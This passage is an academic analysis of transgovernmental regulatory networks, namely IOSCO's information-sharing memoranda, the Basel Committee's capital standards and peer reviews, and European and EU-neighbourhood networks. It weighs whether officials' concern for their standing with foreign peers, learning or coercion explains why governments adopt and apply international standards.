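A third possibility is that regulators sign the multilateral memorandum because it becomes more useful to them as their partners join. A regulator tends to have bilateral memoranda with the agencies whose information it needs most. When those agencies sign the multilateral memorandum, which demands more of them, the regulator gains more by signing too. Raustiala makes this argument by comparing regulatory networks to telephone networks, which become more useful to each user as others join. Van der Heijden and Schalk controlled for the number of partners a regulator had, since agencies with more foreign business would need the memorandum more. That control does not measure how much more useful the memorandum becomes when a regulator's existing partners sign.

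The 2007 complaints give some support for the learning explanation, because agencies that wanted to sign but could not complete the application needed help more than shaming. But the complaints may not show the agencies' real reasons, since officials explaining a delay to IOSCO were unlikely to say that they didn't care what their colleagues thought.

Better data could separate the explanations. If learning matters most, the first partner with a similar legal system to adopt the standards should have a large effect and later ones should add little, because one example may be enough to show an agency how to rewrite its law. Pressure to conform should keep growing as the share of partners that have adopted rises, and should be strongest when only a few agencies have not. The usefulness of matching a partner's standards should depend on how much business the two markets do with each other. Van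 der Heijden and Schalk measure the share of all partners that have adopted, which counts a neighbour with the same legal code and a distant agency with little in common equally.

### Powerful regulators and insider-trading rules

In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) also studied securities regulators but came to a different conclusion about power. They examined insider-trading rules in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt such rules, and IOSCO members were more likely to enforce them afterwards.

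The first result fits what Raustiala found about the SEC, but it does not establish coercion. A regulator with close ties to the SEC might adopt standards because it fears losing access to American markets, or because it sent its lawyers on SEC courses and found the arguments convincing. Countries that already planned to clean up their stock markets may also have sought out the SEC.

The result on enforcement matters more to the argument about standing. A law against insider trading is easy to show to foreigners, while prosecuting a well-connected banker makes enemies at home and attracts less notice abroad. Officials who only wanted to look respectable could have stopped at passing the law. If IOSCO membership led them to enforce it too, its influence went beyond encouraging a concern for appearances.

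But membership may not have been the cause. Agencies that join an international body may have more staff and better lawyers than those that don't. Fellow members can also supply evidence for prosecutions, and Silvers's finding on the SEC shows how much such cooperation can matter. Van der Heijden and Schalk object to using membership as a measure at all, because it treats an agency that sits on every committee and one that sends nobody as equally involved.

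### Central regulators in Europe

In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) studied the Committee of European Securities Regulators, a network of national agencies from the EU, Norway and Iceland. They treated a regulator as more central the more years it had served with others on the board or a working group. They then compared centrality with how far each of the 29 countries had turned a voluntary 2003 standard on checking companies' accounts into compulsory national rules.

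The more central regulators had adopted more of the standard by 2006, but most of the others caught up by 2010. On a scale where 0 means no adoption and 1 means full adoption, Maggetti and Gilardi's estimates imply that a country at 0 in 2006 would reach about 0.7 by 2010, and a country at 0.5 would reach nearly 0.9. Part of this catching up is automatic, because countries already at 1 could go no higher.

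This pattern is consistent with the idea that frequent contact makes officials conform sooner. In the committee's own survey, 75 percent of national regulators rated its influence on national rules as quite high or very high, and none rated it as low. But among newer EU members, countries with larger financial industries tended to have more central regulators, which suggests that agencies with more at stake made more effort to participate. Central regulators may therefore have adopted the standard early because they needed it, or because they had made sure it suited them.

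Maggetti and Gilardi doubt that control over the standard's text explains much, since central regulators adopted the standard sooner but did not necessarily adopt more of it in the end. They put more weight on central regulators' better information. Unlike van der Heijden and Schalk, they did not model how regulators came to hold their positions in the network together with adoption, and with only 29 countries they could control for few other causes. Their study therefore adds only modest support for peer influence.

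The committee also had a panel through which members reviewed one another's progress and identified who was behind. The panel may have affected the less central regulators in the same way that IOSCO's deadlines affected late signatories, although Maggetti and Gilardi did not test this.

### How power and peers can both matter

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they use different definitions of power. Bach and Newman looked at ties to powerful regulators, while van der Heijden and Schalk looked at ties to agencies with many agreements. A regulator could easily defer to the SEC and ignore a well-connected agency from a small country.

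Power may also affect the content of a standard more than the order in which agencies adopt it. Austin notes that secrecy laws had long frustrated the SEC and caused some of its cases to fail. The memorandum addresses this problem, and it emerged when the United States was pressing hardest for cooperation. Once the text was settled, every regulator knew what the Americans wanted. Differences between agencies' partners can explain why one agency signs ten years before another, while a pressure that applies to all of them at once can't.

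The two standards also appeared at different times. In 1977 many countries had no rules against insider trading, so few regulators had peers to copy, and pressure from a powerful agency may have been the only reason to act. By 2002 securities regulators had worked together in IOSCO for two decades, and most accepted that they should help one another. Their peers' decisions could then determine when they adopted a standard, though reluctant regulators eventually needed a threat of penalties. This sequence of agency pressure, then peer influence, then threats of penalties fits all three studies, but it is a conjecture because none of them followed one standard through all its stages.

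A more demanding standard, the Enhanced memorandum that IOSCO approved in 2017, is now spreading through the same network. According to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, signatories can also obtain auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, and can compel people to attend interviews. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 other signatories in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The Enhanced memorandum therefore had 30 signatories after eight years, whereas 62 of the regulators in van der Heijden and Schalk's sample had signed the original after a similar time, by the end of 2009.

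The regulators are largely the same and have more ties than before, so they are probably signing more slowly because the new requirements are harder to meet. A parliament that agreed to open bank records may still refuse to let a securities regulator collect telephone records for a foreign agency. IOSCO (2026) plans to use encouragement, training and reviews to get more agencies to sign. If it adds no penalties, researchers can test peer influence more clearly than they could with the original memorandum, by checking whether the next agencies to sign are those whose partners are already among the thirty signatories.

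## Bank supervisors and compliance with the Basel standards

IOSCO's memorandum is mainly about sharing information between governments. The standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision cost banks money, because they set how much capital a large international bank must have. Capital is the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left there as profit, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the first Basel accord, of 1988, a bank needed capital worth 8 percent of its assets, weighted for risk. A company loan of $100 counted in full and so required $8, while a home mortgage of the same size counted for half and required $4. Banks generally want to hold less capital than supervisors ask for, and a strict supervisor's banks may lose business to banks from more lenient countries. Committee members therefore have good reason to avoid the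 standards, even though their close contact should make peer pressure strong.

### A small club without legal powers

Two bank failures in 1974 led to the creation of the Basel Committee. German supervisors closed Herstatt, a Cologne bank, at the end of their working day, before it had delivered dollars it owed in New York. According to Zaring's *The Globalized Governance of Finance*, this halted currency trading around the world. Franklin National Bank of New York failed the same year after its Italian owner drained its capital, which American regulators had been unable to see him doing. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries set up the Committee that December. Its first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, told the members they were there to learn from one another and should not make far-fetched attempts to harmonize their systems.

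At first, officials from the central banks and supervisory agencies of twelve countries took part in the Basel Committee. The Committee roughly doubled in size in 2009 and now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Members meet several times a year, and supervisors on loan from them make up most of the small secretariat. Many people stay in this work for years. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Governor Michael Barr thanked the central bank's staff that March for their part in the Basel negotiations and said many of them had worked on these issues since the 2008 financial crisis.

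The economist Charles Goodhart, who used the Committee's archives for a history of its years up to 1997, describes a body that decided by consensus. The Committee could not bind anyone, so outvoting an important country would have achieved little. But members did not always agree because they were convinced, and the Committee's founding achievement, a common minimum for bank capital, owed a good deal to coercion. Members had discussed capital for years without settling on a minimum when the United States and Britain announced one of their own in January 1987. Japanese and other foreign banks then faced the prospect of meeting it in New York and London, and by December the Committee had a common proposal.

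Participants liked the Basel Committee's privacy. Huib Muller, a former chairman whom Zaring quotes, spoke of "our hidden secret world of the supervisory continent". Privacy helps colleagues speak frankly, as it did for the EU ambassadors, but it also makes it hard to know whether reputation influenced officials, because minutes record what they agreed to but seldom why one of them gave way.

Officials in Basel may have cared what bankers thought of them, as well as what foreign supervisors thought. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International ‘Soft Law’ in Finance*, reports that the Committee lacked the expertise to write its second accord, Basel II, alone and relied on big banks for technical help. Other scholars she cites describe a single policy community of regulators and international bankers. If officials wanted to look sophisticated to that wider group,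 this would have pushed them towards rules the banks liked.

### How members grade one another

The Committee began to review its members' rules in 2012, under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. A senior official from one member leads a small team of specialists from others. The country under review answers a long questionnaire comparing its rules with the Basel text. The team studies the answers, visits the country to question its regulators and some of its banks, and lists the differences. For each difference that could matter, it uses data from the country's banks to estimate the effect on their capital ratios. Other officials check the draft report for consistency with earlier reviews before the full Committee approves it.

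The country receives a grade for each part of the rules and one overall. "Compliant" means it has met all the minimum provisions without material differences, and "largely compliant" means only minor provisions are missing. A "materially non-compliant" country has failed to meet key provisions, or has differences that could materially affect financial stability or fair competition between banks. The lowest grade is "non-compliant". The Committee publishes the report with the country's response. The grade covers the text of the rules and not how strictly inspectors apply them, so a country can earn the top grade even if its practice departs from its law.

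Review teams share their findings before they assign grades, so a country can improve its result by changing its rules before a cut-off date, and regulators have often done this. Switzerland, China and Brazil all corrected faults during their reviews in 2013, and all three were graded compliant. Their regulators could make most of the corrections themselves, by issuing a circular or similar text. Many of the faults were also technical and easy to fix, so the amendments show that officials preferred a good grade to a bad one but are little evidence of whether they would have made harder changes to get one.

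The EU had less room to make quick corrections because changing its capital legislation required the agreement of governments and the European Parliament. In December 2014 it was graded materially non-compliant overall, the lowest grade any member got for its capital rules. Among other things, the reviewers objected to an exemption that let banks hold no capital against one kind of risk on derivatives traded with many companies, pension funds and governments. The United States was graded largely compliant. One of its weaknesses was securitization, the packaging of loans into securities, where American law forbids regulators to rely on credit ratings as the Basel text did.

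The EU case helps a little to separate supervisors' fear of their colleagues' judgement from their fear of investors' reaction. The EU's law had been public since the middle of 2013, so investors already knew about the exemption when the grade came out and could have priced it in. The grade mostly added the public judgement of fellow supervisors. It had little effect on the law, as the EU kept the derivatives exemption when it revised its capital rules in 2019 and again in 2024. European supervisors may well have found this embarrassing, but they did not write the legislation.

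Peers' opinions can also have material consequences even when investors do not react. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Barr wants foreign regulators to believe that American banks face strong enough standards. A supervisor in London or Frankfurt who doubts the American rules can ask the local subsidiaries of American banks to hold more capital. Fear of that response would count as coercion, even though the response would come from colleagues.

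### Verdier's case against the network

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, published three years before the peer reviews began, Verdier argues that legislatures, courts and other controls tie regulators to domestic interests. Their negotiations therefore reflect who would gain or lose from each possible standard. Specialist regulators cannot compensate the losers, so either they weaken the standard until nobody objects or powerful states impose the version they prefer. After the agreement, each regulator comes under pressure to favour its home industry, and a network that cannot monitor or punish its members cannot stop compliance from breaking down.

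His evidence is the history of the 1988 accord. The accord raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s, but banks gradually got their national regulators to implement it more loosely, and the Committee could do almost nothing to stop this. Banking interests then drove the reform that produced Basel II, which tied requirements more closely to banks' own methods of managing risk. The 2008 crisis exposed the weakness of that approach.

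The Committee has since answered part of this criticism with its peer reviews, which are a fairly thorough form of monitoring. But they do not enforce the standards, and the EU's conduct after 2014 is what Verdier would have predicted. His expectation that standards unravel has held up less well, since Basel III, which the Committee agreed in 2010, required more and better capital than Basel II. Verdier could reasonably reply that the crisis had changed what voters wanted, so regulators were still responding to domestic demands. But this would mean that a network standard can recover as well as decay, depending on politics that have little to do with the network.

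### Agreement abroad and resistance at home

Quaglia asks why the United States and the EU each failed to comply with one of the Basel accords, even though they had more influence over the accords than anyone else. American regulators promoted Basel II but did not put it into effect before the crisis. The EU helped negotiate Basel III but departed from core parts of it. Power cannot explain this, since powerful states should have little trouble complying with rules they shaped. The number of institutions able to block a rule doesn't explain it either, because both jurisdictions have many and the number did not change much between the accords.

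She attributes this to different people taking part at each stage. In Basel, regulators negotiate without a formal mandate, and large international banks lobby them early and effectively. Elected politicians show little interest. The Basel II talks gathered pace in June 1999, but neither Congress nor the European Parliament held a hearing until February 2003. When governments start implementing the agreement at home, politicians become interested, and smaller banks and the firms that borrow from them find it much easier to be heard.

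| Case | Who stood to lose at home | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II, United States | Thousands of small banks outside the new rules | Adopted late, in December 2007, with extra limits |
| Basel II, EU | Few banks, with estimated changes in capital from −3 to +2 percent | Adopted in 2006 |
| Basel III, United States | Small banks, until regulators gave them relief | Adopted in 2013, graded largely compliant |
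| Basel III, EU | Continental banks and the firms they lend to | Adopted with changes, graded materially non-compliant |

American regulators planned to apply Basel II to only about a dozen large banks. A study after the accord estimated that these banks' capital requirements would fall by about 15 percent on average, and by more than 26 percent at half of them. About 7,000 other banks would have stayed under the old rules and faced competitors with lower costs. Nearly every member of the House of Representatives has small banks in their district, while the largest banks are concentrated in a few states. Congress held hearings, one federal agency worried about financial stability, and the regulators added safeguards that limited the reductions. Several of the big banks, which cared about complying with the international standard as long as it saved them money, complained that the result was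 no longer Basel II.

Small banks objected to Basel III too. A petition with more than 14,000 signatures asked for an exemption, and more than fifty senators wrote to the regulators. This time the regulators eased the rules for small banks and kept them strict for large ones. They could do this without departing far from the standard because the Basel accords are meant for internationally active banks. The EU applied Basel III to all its banks, which made the same compromise harder. EU banks and business associations jointly warned about the effect on credit for smaller firms, and the European Parliament agreed to reduce the capital that banks need for loans to those firms.

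Quaglia's account fits her four cases well, but four cases are too few to show how often it holds, and the losers are easier to identify once they have complained. It also doesn't establish what motivated the regulators at the first stage. The Federal Reserve was keen on Basel II, but so were the biggest American banks, so its support need not reflect any concern for colleagues abroad. European regulators are a better test, because in the Basel III talks they rejected their own banks' request for lighter treatment of loans to smaller firms, although they would have to face those banks at home. They may have been responding to peer pressure, or they may have thought the banks were wrong, having just lived through a banking crisis.

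### Cooperation under a sceptical president

Zaring gives the most confident reply to the critics, concluding that cooperation is "sticky". He wrote during Donald Trump's first presidency and noticed that financial regulators were keeping their international commitments while the United States withdrew from many others. Jerome Powell, whom Trump chose to lead the Federal Reserve, called international regulatory cooperation "essential". Randal Quarles, whom Trump chose to oversee bank supervision there, campaigned successfully to chair the Financial Stability Board, the network that the other financial networks belong to. The Treasury generally supported finishing the Basel reforms.

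He suggests several reasons. The process may have convinced even officials who favoured lighter rules, they may have had no choice because finance is global, and forty years of working together may have made cooperation a habit. These correspond roughly to persuasion, material interest and tacit acculturation. Quarles's wish to chair a network of his peers looks like status-seeking, but the chair also brings influence over rules that affect American banks. Officials also risk very little by praising cooperation.

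Zaring himself describes a two-step process in which networks make policy and national agencies later turn it into binding rules. His evidence of continuity comes mostly from the first step. In December 2017, during Trump's first year in office, American regulators joined the rest of the Committee in agreeing to the final part of Basel III. They did not propose rules to implement it until July 2023, under another president.

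### Where the final Basel III rules stand

The final part of Basel III limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. The main limit is the output floor. Once fully in force, it prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the regulators' standardized method would give. If the standardized method gives $100 million and the bank's own model gives $50 million, the bank must use $72.5 million.

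The American agencies proposed a different rule on 19 March 2026. Barr explains that, for trading, it drops the floor and makes the standardized result a cap. The bank in the example could use its own figure of $50 million, and if its model gave $120 million, it would need to count only $100 million. Barr found more than 20 material departures that weaken the standard and voted against the proposal. The other six members of the Federal Reserve's board voted for it. Staff told the board that the package would reduce the largest banks' main capital requirement by 2.4 percent, or by 4.8 percent together with changes to the stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession. According to Banking Dive, Barr's own earlier proposals would have raised the biggest banks' requirements by 19 percent in one version and 9 percent in a later one.

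The proposal is also stricter than Basel III in one important respect, because it stops banks from using their own models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Staff said American requirements would still be higher overall than the Basel standards. A country can exceed the international minimum overall and still fall below it for trading, where its banks compete most directly with foreign ones.

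| | Most of the final rules | Rules on trading risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed in March 2026, not final by 1 December | Part of the same proposal |
| EU | In force since January 2025 | Relief planned from 2027 to the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027 | Due in January 2027, with the modelling rules a year later |

Bautzer and Wilkes, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026), pointed out that the American proposal had no date for banks to comply. In June five trade groups asked for changes that would make it even lighter by reducing the capital charges, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Groups Push to Reduce Basel Proposal Capital Charges* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December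 that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, but she gave no date.

The European Commission announced its three-year relief on 4 June, and EU governments and the European Parliament had six months to veto it. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, as saying that Europe's banks must be able to compete "on equal terms" with foreign ones, though she also affirmed the EU's commitment to the Basel standards. The Commission intends to do more than delay the rules. In May, Wilkes reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (2026) that it would start work on new trading rules to keep a level playing field with the United States. At the start of December, it was still deciding what those rules should contain, according to Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised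 rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026).

Britain's regulator had postponed its rules in January 2025 to wait for clarity about American plans. But Canada, Japan and Switzerland had adopted the trading rules by then without waiting for the Americans, although Canada later stopped raising its output floor before it reached the agreed level. The European response gives some support to Barr's warning of a "race to the bottom".

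### Whether standing counted

The two-stage account needs some adjustment for the American case, because in 2026 the regulators themselves proposed the departures from Basel. Elected politicians had acted earlier, by choosing who would lead the regulators. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, an article from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours the lighter rules, says that Bowman's confirmation in Barr's former post changed the trajectory "almost overnight". The holder of this post represents the Federal Reserve among foreign supervisors. Presidents of different parties chose Barr and Bowman for it, and the two drew opposite conclusions about how closely to follow Basel. They probably held most of their views before they took the post. The staff who had spent years in the negotiations stayed, but the board made the decision.

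In her *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Bowman said that the board should ask whether a departure from the Basel standard was reasonable and suited American banks, rather than whether the rule matched the standard. She said she would question American membership of the Committee if it demanded "blind adherence", but added that it does not. An official worried about what foreign supervisors thought of her would be unlikely to say this in public.

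Still, nobody on either side of the Atlantic disowned the standard. Bowman called the departures modest and said the package would bring the United States closer to fulfilling its commitment to the 2017 agreement. Governor Lisa Cook, who also voted for it, said that leadership in international bodies helps American banks compete on equal terms. A staff member told the board that the agencies needed to discuss their adjustments with foreign counterparts, in the hope of a more consistent framework. Albuquerque presented the European delay as temporary. Officials who did not care about their standing would have had less reason to explain themselves this way. But the explanations also protect their banks from stricter treatment abroad, and they did not change any capital requirement.

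The scope of the European delay is more informative than the language. The EU kept the new rules on ordinary lending in force and suspended those on trading, where its banks face American rivals. If European supervisors had mainly been copying their peers, they would have had no particular reason to limit the delay to trading. Officials also said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority had agreed to the delay, so supervisors did not object that politicians were overruling them.

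Ahdieh's stag hunt would explain the delay as a loss of confidence, since the EU would rather have strict rules everywhere but will not adopt them alone. Verdier would expect the EU to take an advantage for its banks whatever others did, and the EU's treatment of derivatives after 2013, when American rules were closer to the standard, supports him. The American decision will allow a better test. If the United States restored the floor in its final rules and the EU still made its own relief permanent, a lack of confidence in the Americans could no longer explain the EU's choice.

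## How an official's standing abroad becomes government conduct

The Federal Reserve staff who spent years negotiating the Basel standards had no vote on the rules the United States proposed in 2026. Most officials in regulatory networks are in a similar position. However much they value the respect of foreign colleagues, they can change policy only if they have power over it or can influence the people who do.

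### People, states and organizations

Alvarez (2005), in *Do States Socialize?*, complained that Goodman and Jinks's theory of acculturation was "oddly depopulated". He argued that people, not states, take on norms, so a theory of how norms spread has to take into account who these people are, what kind of bureaucracy they work in, and which professional communities they belong to abroad. His evidence was Simpson's history of Britain and the Genocide Convention. Britain voted for the text in 1948 partly out of concern for its standing, but did not ratify the treaty until 1970.

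The delay arose largely because the Foreign Office felt the embarrassment and the Home Office did not. The Foreign Office dealt with other governments and worried about Britain's reputation among them, while the Home Office answered to Parliament's concerns and suspected diplomats of caring too much about prestige. A Foreign Office official wrote in 1955 that the department would have recommended joining long before, but had met "solid obstruction of the kind that only the Home Office can produce". Government lawyers also raised objections, such as the work of drafting the necessary legislation. According to Alvarez, it took a new Labour government to get the officials to act.

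The Foreign Office was also partly to blame. The Home Office was willing to ratify the treaty with a reservation to protect political asylum, that is, a formal statement exempting Britain from part of the treaty. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, rejected this because he thought reservations on a treaty's central articles were wrong in principle. His loyalty to the norms of international lawyers helped delay ratification, which would have improved Britain's standing.

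Goodman and Jinks conceded Alvarez's main point and agreed that researchers still had to find out which individuals are socialized, in what ways and under what conditions. But they defended the study of whole states by comparing a state to other complex organizations, which have purposes of their own and respond to the culture around them. They argued that someone who relied only on case studies of how a hundred countries wrote their constitutions would find a bewildering variety of institutions and personalities, but would miss how strikingly similar the constitutions are.

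The comparison works for constitutions because most of the people who help write one know the same foreign models. A regulatory network reaches only a few specialists, and the minister who must approve their proposal may never have heard of the committee they sit on. Goodman and Jinks's reply therefore applies better to an agency than to a state. A securities commission deals with foreign commissions all the time, and its board, lawyers and inspectors may all come to compare themselves with their foreign counterparts, while members of parliament mostly compare themselves with other politicians. Similar securities laws in many countries would show that parliaments often act, but not that they act because officials care about their foreign colleagues.

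### Four routes from the official to policy

The easiest route is for an agency to use its existing powers. It can issue a circular, tell its inspectors to look for something new, or answer foreign requests for information more quickly. The Swiss, Chinese and Brazilian regulators who corrected their rules during the Basel reviews mostly did it this way. No minister has to agree, so the first obstacles are inside the agency, such as a superior's objections. A government that dislikes the result can still replace the agency's head or ask parliament to narrow its powers. Agency heads who expect this may hold back without being threatened.

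Officials can also influence policy by drafting it. A minister who wants a law on crypto-assets usually needs specialists to write the definitions. The specialists may take these from text their network has agreed, and few ministers will notice or care. But the wording can still change after the bill leaves the specialists. Members of parliament can amend it, as the European Parliament did with the Basel treatment of loans to smaller firms, and lobbyists have time to study details that ministers overlooked and press for changes.

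Advice to ministers is a weaker route because a minister can refuse it. Foreign supervisors' low opinion of an official doesn't affect the minister, so the official has to present the concern as one the minister shares. The British attorney general did this in 1948 when he warned of being left in a minority with South Africa. A bank supervisor might warn that foreign authorities will demand more capital from the country's banks. Presenting concerns this way makes the official's own motive hard to trace, since the files will contain only the arguments that suited the minister. Alvarez doubts that the British officials would have called their behavior mimicry. He thinks most would have said they were serving Britain's interests.

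The slowest route is promotion. A committee delegate may later run the agency or advise the finance minister, and can then approve measures that once needed someone else's approval. Governments can block this by appointing people with other views, as American presidents have done with the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. The new job may also change the official, especially one who followed a standard mainly to fit in with other supervisors.

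Staff rotation matters most for the slowest routes. Suppose a quarter of officials leave their posts each year. An official who attended a meeting has a 75 percent chance of still being in the post a year later to issue a circular. If the change requires a law that takes four years, the chance falls to 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 32 percent. A successor may want the same law, but has probably not yet met the foreign colleagues who made it seem important.

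### Agencies that gain independence through networks

Agency autonomy is how far an agency can decide and act without approval from ministers or parliament. It can be formal, granted by statute, or exist only in practice. Networks may increase this autonomy, which would make an agency less dependent on persuading others. In *Transnational Bureaucratic Politics*, Tobias Bach and colleagues (2016) review research on the subject, nearly all of it about the EU. They treat it as well established that agencies in European networks become more independent of their ministries. One study they cite found that these agencies also become more independent of the industries they regulate.

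Data protection shows how this can happen. An informal network of national privacy agencies pressed for an EU directive on data privacy and got one despite strong initial opposition. The directive bound ministers whom agency officials might have failed to persuade at home. The Dutch agency later gained a high degree of formal independence, partly through the European network's initiatives and resources, and then used the network's resources to influence Dutch policy.

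German regulators of energy and financial markets gained autonomy without any change in their formal position. They took part in European decisions and knew more about those decisions than their ministries did, which gave them more say in developing policy at home. Some scholars call such agencies "double-hatted" because they serve both a national ministry and the European Commission.

The direction of causation is not always clear, because agencies that are already independent may find it easier to take part in networks. In telecommunications, the European Commission had member states set up independent regulators before the European network formed. The EU also has binding law and a Commission that gains from working directly with national agencies. An IOSCO member in a dispute with its ministry has no comparable ally, so the European findings probably overstate how much a purely voluntary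 network can do for its members' independence.

Even an agency that gains autonomy may not use it to please foreign peers. Bach and colleagues argue that agencies mainly protect their responsibilities and their reputation at home. National police forces give too little information to Europol, the EU's police agency, because they fear losing cases and the credit for solving them. Border guards contribute more readily to joint operations under Frontex, the EU's border agency, because each country depends on its neighbours to guard their stretch of the frontier. But they tend to oppose giving Frontex more capacity of its own, in case it becomes a rival. In these examples, agencies cooperate when it helps them do their job, and a good reputation among foreign colleagues does not seem to make up for a loss at home.

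Regulatory oversight bodies have much less autonomy. They check the quality of the rules that ministries propose, for example by examining estimates of costs and benefits, and they usually work close to the centre of government. *Relational dynamics under close supervision* (Bravo-Laguna and Levi-Faur, 2025) examines how these bodies cooperate across borders, using interviews and a statistical model that estimates which characteristics make a tie between two bodies more likely. Although oversight has spread around the world, the bodies have created few formal channels for cooperation. They cooperate more when their countries have similar administrative traditions, and they look to innovative bodies for best practices. Bodies with similar arrangements or preferences seldom exchange ideas, although they might have the most to teach one another.

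Bravo-Laguna and Levi-Faur suggest this may be because the bodies depend heavily on the politicians they answer to. If they are right, low autonomy interrupts the sequence near the beginning as well as at the end, because officials who can decide very little have less reason to seek out foreign colleagues. Another explanation is that oversight bodies have little need of one another. An official can check a cost estimate alone, while a securities regulator may need records from abroad to finish an insider-trading case.

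### Whether governments near the EU changed their practices

Freyburg's survey in Morocco linked contact with EU officials to more democratic answers. In *Policy-specific effects of transgovernmental cooperation*, Shyrokykh (2019) used statistics on human rights and public administration in the former Soviet republics to study whether such contact changes conduct, and for how long. She found that networks of officials can improve practices, but the improvement may depend on the policy and be rather short-lived.

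Improvements may fade because officials go back to their old habits when European colleagues stop paying attention, which would suggest role playing. The people who attended the meetings may also move to other posts, or the government may lose interest once a project's funding ends. Whatever the cause, the finding fits poorly with Goodman and Jinks's claim that acculturation produces lasting habits.

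Shyrokykh and Rimkutė (2019), in *EU Rules Beyond its Borders*, examined seven policy fields in eleven countries near the EU, including Ukraine, Georgia, Egypt and Morocco, from 2006 to 2016. They counted the workshops, study visits and expert missions held under the EU's Technical Assistance and Information Exchange scheme (TAIEX). They used the European Commission's reports on each country to score its yearly progress towards EU standards from 0 (none) to 3 (good). They tested whether more events were followed by more progress a year later, allowing for earlier progress, national income, population and the effectiveness of the government.

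| Policy field | Average events per country per year | Estimated effect of events (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 2.1 | 0.103 (0.05) |
| Asylum | 1.2 | 1.273 (0.54) |
| Aviation | 0.1 | 0.847 (0.41) |
| Border control | 0.4 | 0.003 (0.19) |
| Health | 1.5 | 0.020 (0.09) |
| Food safety | 1.6 | 0.029 (0.07) |
| Environment | 1.0 | −0.057 (0.13) |

Only the estimates for police, asylum and aviation are statistically significant. Shyrokykh and Rimkutė attribute this pattern to shared interests, since both sides want safe aircraft and effective policing, and reforms in these fields don't threaten rulers. This is plausible, but border control is just as much a shared interest, and its estimate is almost zero. The aviation result is also based on few events, an average of 0.09 a year, or about eleven in all eleven countries over the whole period.

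Material incentives could explain some of the progress on asylum. The EU made asylum policy part of its negotiations on visa-free travel with Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, and gave Ukraine money to improve its facilities for asylum seekers. A government that wants visa-free travel for its citizens has a good reason to reform its asylum policy, whatever its officials think of their European colleagues. Shyrokykh and Rimkutė also acknowledge that the Commission's preferences may have affected the progress scores, because it both ran the scheme and wrote the reports.

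Shyrokykh and Rimkutė doubt that short events alone can socialize anyone. They expected the events to work better where EU agencies, such as the aviation safety agency, were also involved and kept up more regular contact. This additional effect was not statistically significant in any of the seven fields. With only 69 observations per field, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the evidence fits technical help and material inducement better than it fits officials gradually coming to care about their colleagues' opinions.

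### Rules adopted but not applied

Some governments adopt a rule but do little to apply it. Goodman and Jinks argue that this decoupling occurs because a government ratifies a treaty or writes rights into its constitution to meet other states' expectations, but follows its own preferences in daily practice, which foreigners watch less closely. Regulatory networks also leave room for decoupling, since IOSCO's screening and the Basel Committee's grades both cover rules rather than practice. Decoupling can also be unintentional, as when an agency supports a law but has too few inspectors to apply it.

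Critics fear that acculturation makes the gap between commitment and practice permanent by earning governments respect for promises they don't keep. In *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, Goodman and Jinks (2008) answer that acculturation generally does not prevent deeper reform and will often promote it. Their earlier reply to Alvarez describes three ways this can happen under the right conditions.

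A new rule can strengthen people at home who want it to work. When a government signs a human rights treaty, human rights groups gain legitimacy, and citizens may feel bold enough to demand redress. This effect requires an organized group that cares about the rule and has some way to act, such as a court that will hear its case. Financial standards often lack such a group. Investors who lose money to insider trading may sue or complain, but few citizens campaign for banks to hold more capital.

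Officials who publicly praise a norm can also come under pressure to follow it, because they create expectations and face criticism if they don't meet them. The philosopher Jon Elster called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Cognitive dissonance may lead some officials to believe what they say. Their support may also suggest to other reluctant governments that opposition is declining. These effects depend on an audience that remembers what officials said, which is more likely when the subject is torture than when it is the valuation of investment funds.

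The standard for earning respect can also rise. Once governments learn that a signature means little, a country that wants the same credit has to pass a law, and eventually it may have to show results. IOSCO's Enhanced memorandum resembles this process, since it appeared when most regulators had signed the original and signing no longer set an agency apart. However, it raises the standard mainly by requiring wider legal powers, which an agency can acquire without using them much.

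These arguments are not fully consistent. Empty promises encourage reluctant governments only while those governments believe them, but earning respect takes more only after they stop believing them. The two effects can happen in sequence, but a government that decides everyone else is pretending might equally conclude that it needn't try any harder.

Goodman and Jinks cite a 2005 study of human rights treaties by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, who argued that insincere ratifications eventually led to better practices. Goodman and Jinks have reservations about how the study measured abuses. Shyrokykh's short-lived improvements count somewhat against Goodman and Jinks's argument, because the change faded when, by their account, it should have deepened. They think another twenty to forty years might be acceptable for building a global human rights culture, but the Basel Committee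 agreed three successive capital accords between 1988 and 2010, so shallow compliance with one may not have time to deepen before the next replaces it.

Alvarez objects that the theory doesn't explain when a government moves from a symbolic step to a costly one. He suspects that officials weigh costs and benefits in all but the most routine decisions, and that acculturation alone works best where countries mainly need to coordinate. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each country gains by cheating whatever the others do, he expects them to need persuasion or coercion. This fits the Basel evidence fairly well. Regulators corrected small faults to earn a good grade, but the EU kept its exemption for derivatives.

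### Answering to foreign peers

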